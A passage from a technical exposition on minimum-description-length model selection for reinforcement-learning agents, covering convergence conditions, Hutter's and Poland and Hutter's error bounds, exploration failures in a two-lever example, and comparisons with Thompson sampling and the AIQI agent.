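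Suppose the agent has stood on the dispenser for 1,000 steps. The true model needs about 811 bits to encode which steps gave a reward. Another model contains that record, so it needs no bits for the data, but its own complexity is about 811 bits plus a modest overhead. At $\lambda = 1$, moving the record into the model saves nothing, and the totals differ only by the overhead and the complexity of the true model. At $\lambda = 2$, the true model's data term doubles to about 1,623 bits, so the memorising model's total is lower by hundreds of bits. The memorising model's predictions for the next step have no support in the data, and when one fails, the agent replaces the model with another that has memorised one more step.

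There is a general condition that keeps such models in check. Hutter proves that MDL predictions converge to the truth if the sum of $2^{-K(\nu)}$ over the class is finite. Since the penalised rule is the same as the $\lambda = 1$ rule with complexities $K(\nu)/\lambda$, the condition for the penalised rule is

$$\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)/\lambda} < \infty.$$

A finite class always meets this condition. For an infinite list with $K(\nu_i) = 2\log_2 i$, the terms are $i^{-2/\lambda}$, and their sum is finite only if $\lambda < 2$. With Kolmogorov complexity, the Kraft inequality guarantees a finite sum for $\lambda \le 1$. For $\lambda > 1$ the sum is infinite, because $K(i)$ exceeds $\log_2 i$ by at most a term of order $\log_2\log_2 i$, so the terms shrink at most slightly faster than $i^{-1/\lambda}$. The largest value the theorem allows for the class of all computable environments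 is therefore $\lambda = 1$, which is also where the rule has its simplest Bayesian meaning.

### Predictions that merge with the truth

Hutter's theorem concerns a learner that observes a random sequence and selects a model $\sigma_t$ by the rule with $\lambda = 1$. The class can be any countable set of models that contains the true one, $\mu$. With probability 1,

$$\sup_A\big|\sigma_t(A\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(A\mid x_{<t})\big| \to 0,$$

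where $x_{<t}$ is the data so far and $A$ ranges over all events in the infinite future. Such an event may be "the next symbol is 1" or "no 1 ever occurs again". Probabilists say that the predictions merge with the truth. The theorem needs no assumption that observations are independent or that the source behaves the same way over time. This generality matters for agents, since one mistake can change their future for good.

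For a finite class, the proof uses the ratio $\nu(x_{<t})/\mu(x_{<t})$, which converges with probability 1 for every model $\nu$. If the limit is 0, the code length of the data under $\nu$ eventually exceeds that under $\mu$ by more than any difference in complexity, and the learner stops selecting $\nu$. If the limit is positive, Hutter shows that the predictions of $\nu$ merge with those of $\mu$. So from some step on, every model the learner might select predicts well.

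An infinite class raises a new problem. Each false model may drop out eventually, but there are always more complex ones that might take the lead for a while because they happen to fit the latest data. Hutter deals with all the models after position $m$ at once by combining them into a single mixture with weights proportional to $2^{-K}$. The gambler's argument behind Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the learner selects such models infinitely often to

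$$2^{K(\mu)}\sum_{i>m}2^{-K(\nu_i)}.$$

Because the whole sum is finite, this limit goes to 0 as $m$ grows. For example, let the true model be fourth in an infinite list with $K(\nu_i) = 2\log_2 i$. Then $2^{K(\mu)}$ is 16 and the sum beyond $m$ is less than $1/m$, so the probability is below 1% for $m = 1{,}600$. Once the complex models are excluded, the proof for finite classes covers the rest.

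A Bayesian mixture has the same guarantee, with a much shorter proof. The practical reason to select one model is that planning may be easier. In Hutter's example, the class consists of Markov decision processes, which are environments with fully visible states. The selected model is then also a Markov decision process, so standard planning methods apply, whereas a mixture of them generally has no such simple form. Both MDL and Bayesian learning need some model in the class to be at least close to the truth, so Hutter rejects the claim that MDL has the advantage of working even if the truth is outside the class.

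### The price of choosing one model

Merging says nothing about speed. Poland and Hutter measure that by adding up, over all steps, the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the next symbol. If the prior weights sum to at most 1, the totals satisfy

$$\text{mixture: at most } \ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}, \qquad\qquad \text{MDL: at most } \frac{21}{w(\mu)}.$$

With $w(\mu) = 2^{-K(\mu)}$, the bound for the mixture grows in proportion to the complexity of the true model, while the bound for MDL grows exponentially. For a true model of 40 bits, the mixture's bound is about 28 and MDL's is about 23 trillion. Poland and Hutter's *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, an earlier and shorter version of the work, applies these bounds to the universal class of models, with weights determined by Kolmogorov complexity.

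The constant 21 applies to the "static" form of MDL, which selects a model and then uses its prediction, as the penalised agent does. A "dynamic" form finds the shortest description of the data extended by each possible next symbol and compares them. Its constant is 8, or 2 if the resulting probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, but the limit is still of order $1/w(\mu)$.

The general limit cannot be improved, except in its constant. Take $N$ models of equal weight, where the true one predicts ones forever and each of the others predicts a run of ones, of a different length from 0 to $N-2$, followed by zeros. At each of the first $N-1$ steps, both continuations have equally short descriptions, so the dynamic predictor gives the next 1 a probability of only 1/2. Its total squared error is $(N-1)/2$, or about 512 for $N = 1{,}024$, while the mixture's total cannot exceed 6.9.

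Poland and Hutter report a similar result for coins. The true coin is fair, and the $N$ alternatives have biases of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. With equal weights, the total error of static MDL is at least $(N-4)/84$, so it again grows in proportion to $1/w(\mu)$. In the runs of ones, the error stays large for about $1/w(\mu)$ steps, but with the coins it soon becomes small and then shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ for an extremely long time, which Poland and Hutter consider tolerable in practice.

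For independent, identically distributed observations, there are proofs that the error always behaves in this milder way if the weights satisfy a "light tails" condition, $\sum_\nu w(\nu)^\alpha \le 1$ for some $\alpha < 1$. The penalised rule meets this condition whenever $\lambda < 1$ and the complexities satisfy the Kraft inequality. Its weights are $2^{-K(\nu)/\lambda}$, so choosing $\alpha = \lambda$ turns the sum into $\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}$, which is at most 1. This is an argument for setting $\lambda$ a little below 1. A much lower $\lambda$ loosens the general bound on the total error, which becomes $21\cdot 2^{K(\mu)/\lambda}$, so halving $\lambda$ doubles the exponent.

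### Does the agent find the true model?

Aslanides and colleagues state in their survey that if the true environment is in the class, the penalised rule "converges with $\sigma \to \mu$". Hutter's theorem guarantees only that predictions converge, not that the selected model does. The survey's claim is false in general, even for two deterministic models. In the example where lever A gives a reward of 1/2 and lever B gives 1, the simpler model wrongly predicts 0 from B. The agent therefore pulls A, and both models encode every percept in zero bits, so the rule keeps selecting the simpler model for every value of $\lambda$.

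A learner can also keep choosing a false model when it has no actions to choose. Poland and Hutter give an example in which every observation is 0. The true model predicts this with certainty and has prior weight 1/8. The false model has weight 7/8 and gives a 1 at step $t$ the probability $2^{-t}$. It gives an endless run of zeros probability 0.29, and $0.29\times 7/8$ is about 0.25, twice the true model's weight, so the learner never switches. The mistake is harmless because the false model's predictions soon become almost perfect.

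Selection may even fail to settle on any model. Hutter points out that this can happen when a false model's probabilities approach the true ones while passing above and below them again and again. A simpler case from Poland and Hutter concerns a sequence in which ones become ever more probable. Think of a light that is on or off at each step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
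| Probability of light under $\mu$ | 3/4 | 3/4 | 15/16 | 15/16 | 63/64 | 63/64 |
| Probability of light under $\nu$ | 1/2 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 31/32 | 31/32 | 127/128 |
| Ratio $\nu/\mu$ if the light is always on | 0.667 | 0.778 | 0.726 | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.744 |

The light stays on forever with probability 0.47. In that case the ratio converges to about 0.742, falling below this value after every odd step and rising above it after every even step. If $\nu$ is simpler than $\mu$ by exactly the matching amount, about 0.43 bits, then with $\lambda = 1$ the environment with the better penalised score changes at every step forever. This can also happen with whole-number complexities, since changing the first step's probability can move the limit to 1/2, which matches a difference of one bit.

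These switches do not harm a predictor, because $\mu$ and $\nu$ end up making the same predictions. They may harm an agent, because two models can make the same predictions along its current path but have different best actions. Suppose the agent starts on tile 3 of the corridor and sees this light on every tile. The dispenser is on tile 1 under $\mu$ and on tile 5 under $\nu$, and both models have $\theta = 1$. The agent starts with $\nu$ and steps right to tile 4. The lead changes, so it steps left to tile 3. The lead changes again, and it steps right. It moves between these two tiles forever, never completes either plan, and receives nothing, although the dispenser is two steps from where it started. Its predictions are nearly perfect throughout. An agent that kept each model for at least two steps would have found the dispenser.

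Poland and Hutter show that selection settles if each model treats successive observations as independent and every possible symbol has at least some fixed positive probability at every step. Ordinary coins and dice satisfy both conditions. Without independence, selection may never settle, even if the truth is a fair coin. They construct a false model whose probabilities depend on earlier tosses and show that, with suitable weights, the selected model keeps changing forever with probability at least 3/4.

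### The unlucky lever

For an agent, the merging theorem guarantees correct values only for a fixed policy. Hutter warns that following the policy with the highest estimated value is often a bad idea, because such an agent does not explore properly.

An example with two levers shows the reason. Lever A always pays 1/2. Lever B pays 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. The agent has two models, both correct about lever A. The true model puts the probability that B pays at 0.75, and the false one puts it at 0.25. Let the true model be simpler by 3 bits, and let $\lambda = 1$.

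The agent starts with the true model and pulls B. Each payment is three times as probable under the true model as under the false one, so it adds $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of evidence for the true model, and each failure adds the same amount for the false one. The false model scores better once failures outnumber payments by two, because 3.17 bits of evidence then outweigh its 3 bits of extra complexity. The probability that this ever happens is $(0.25/0.75)^2 = 1/9$.

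From then on, the agent pulls A. Both models predict the payment from A with certainty, so neither score changes again, and the agent never returns to B. It earns 1/2 per step when it could average 3/4. Two failures at the start are enough to cause this. The strict agent would do better here because it never drops the true model, which comes first and which no percept can refute.

In the corridor, the penalised agent could also abandon the right tile after a few unlucky steps, but it corrected itself because the false models there overestimated the reward. The false model of lever B predicts too little reward, so acting on it produces no evidence against it.

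A smaller $\lambda$ makes the agent more patient. With $\lambda = 0.1$, failures must outnumber payments by 19 before it gives up on B, an event with probability of about one in 1.2 billion. A smaller $\lambda$ also slows the search, as in the corridor. If the false model is the simpler one, no value of $\lambda$ helps, because the agent starts with A and never pulls B.

An agent that plans with the mixture can act differently on the same evidence. When failures first outnumber payments by two, the true model still has a weight of 8/17, or 47%, under the prior $2^{-K}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, pulling B once more and staying with it only if it pays is worth about 0.55, compared with 0.50 for pulling A forever. The Bayes-optimal agent continues with B, although a longer run of bad luck could still make it stop.

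### Drawing a model at random

Thompson sampling also acts on one model at a time, but it draws that model at random according to the current weights and keeps it for one planning horizon. In the lever example, the penalised agent stops pulling B when the true model has a weight of 47%. A Thompson sampler at that point has a 47% chance of drawing the true model. If it draws the false one, it pulls A, which leaves the weights unchanged, so it has the same chance at the next draw and will eventually return to B. Each pull of B gives an average of 0.79 bits of evidence for the true model, or about 35 bits over a horizon of 44 steps.

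*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class of environments that contains the true one, even when the environments are stochastic. Optimality in mean requires the expected shortfall from the best achievable value to go to zero. Large shortfalls may still occur forever, as long as their probability goes to zero.

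The proof turns on the fact that a model with lasting weight has a lasting chance of being drawn. With high probability, the weights eventually settle, and a finite set of models holds nearly all of them. Each of these models $\rho$ has some minimum chance of being drawn, and so does $\mu$. If $\rho$ disagreed noticeably with the mixture about the results of any of their plans, the sampler would sometimes carry out that plan and the weights would move again. In the end, therefore, $\rho$ and $\mu$ must nearly agree about both $\pi^*_\mu$ and $\pi^*_\rho$, at least within the planning horizon. It follows that

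$$V^*_\mu \approx V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho \le V^*_\rho \approx V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu.$$

The plan that is best for the sampled model is also nearly best in the true environment. The first step of this argument doesn't apply to the penalised agent, because it never uses a model that scores slightly worse than the best one.

Random draws can lose a lot of reward. The thesis gives the example of $n+1$ levers, where the first gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling the first lever. With $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it loses 1 unit of reward over 100 steps. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers on average before it finds the best one, and loses at least one unit on each failure.

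The sampler also did worse than the Bayesian agent in the gridworld experiments by Aslanides and colleagues. Under each model of the maze, the optimal plan is to walk to a particular tile and wait there. The sampler follows this plan for a whole planning horizon, although a few steps without reward would show that the tile is probably empty. The penalised rule reconsiders at every step and can leave sooner, but Aslanides and colleagues did not test it under noise.

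AIQI, an agent that Kim and Lee introduced in 2026, offers another way to keep testing neglected actions. It uses a Bayesian mixture to predict the discounted reward that will follow each action, without modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it chooses an action at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's shortfall eventually stays below any chosen $\varepsilon$ if its settings suit that $\varepsilon$ and its mixture includes the true distribution of rewards under its own behaviour. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the theorem requires $\tau$ to be at most 0.001.

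The same kind of random action would let the penalised agent recover from its unlucky start. With $\tau = 0.001$ and two levers, it would pull B about once in 2,000 steps while it preferred A. Evidence from these pulls would accumulate, and with probability 1 the agent would eventually select the true model and keep it. After that, the random pulls of A would reduce its expected reward by about 0.0001 per step.
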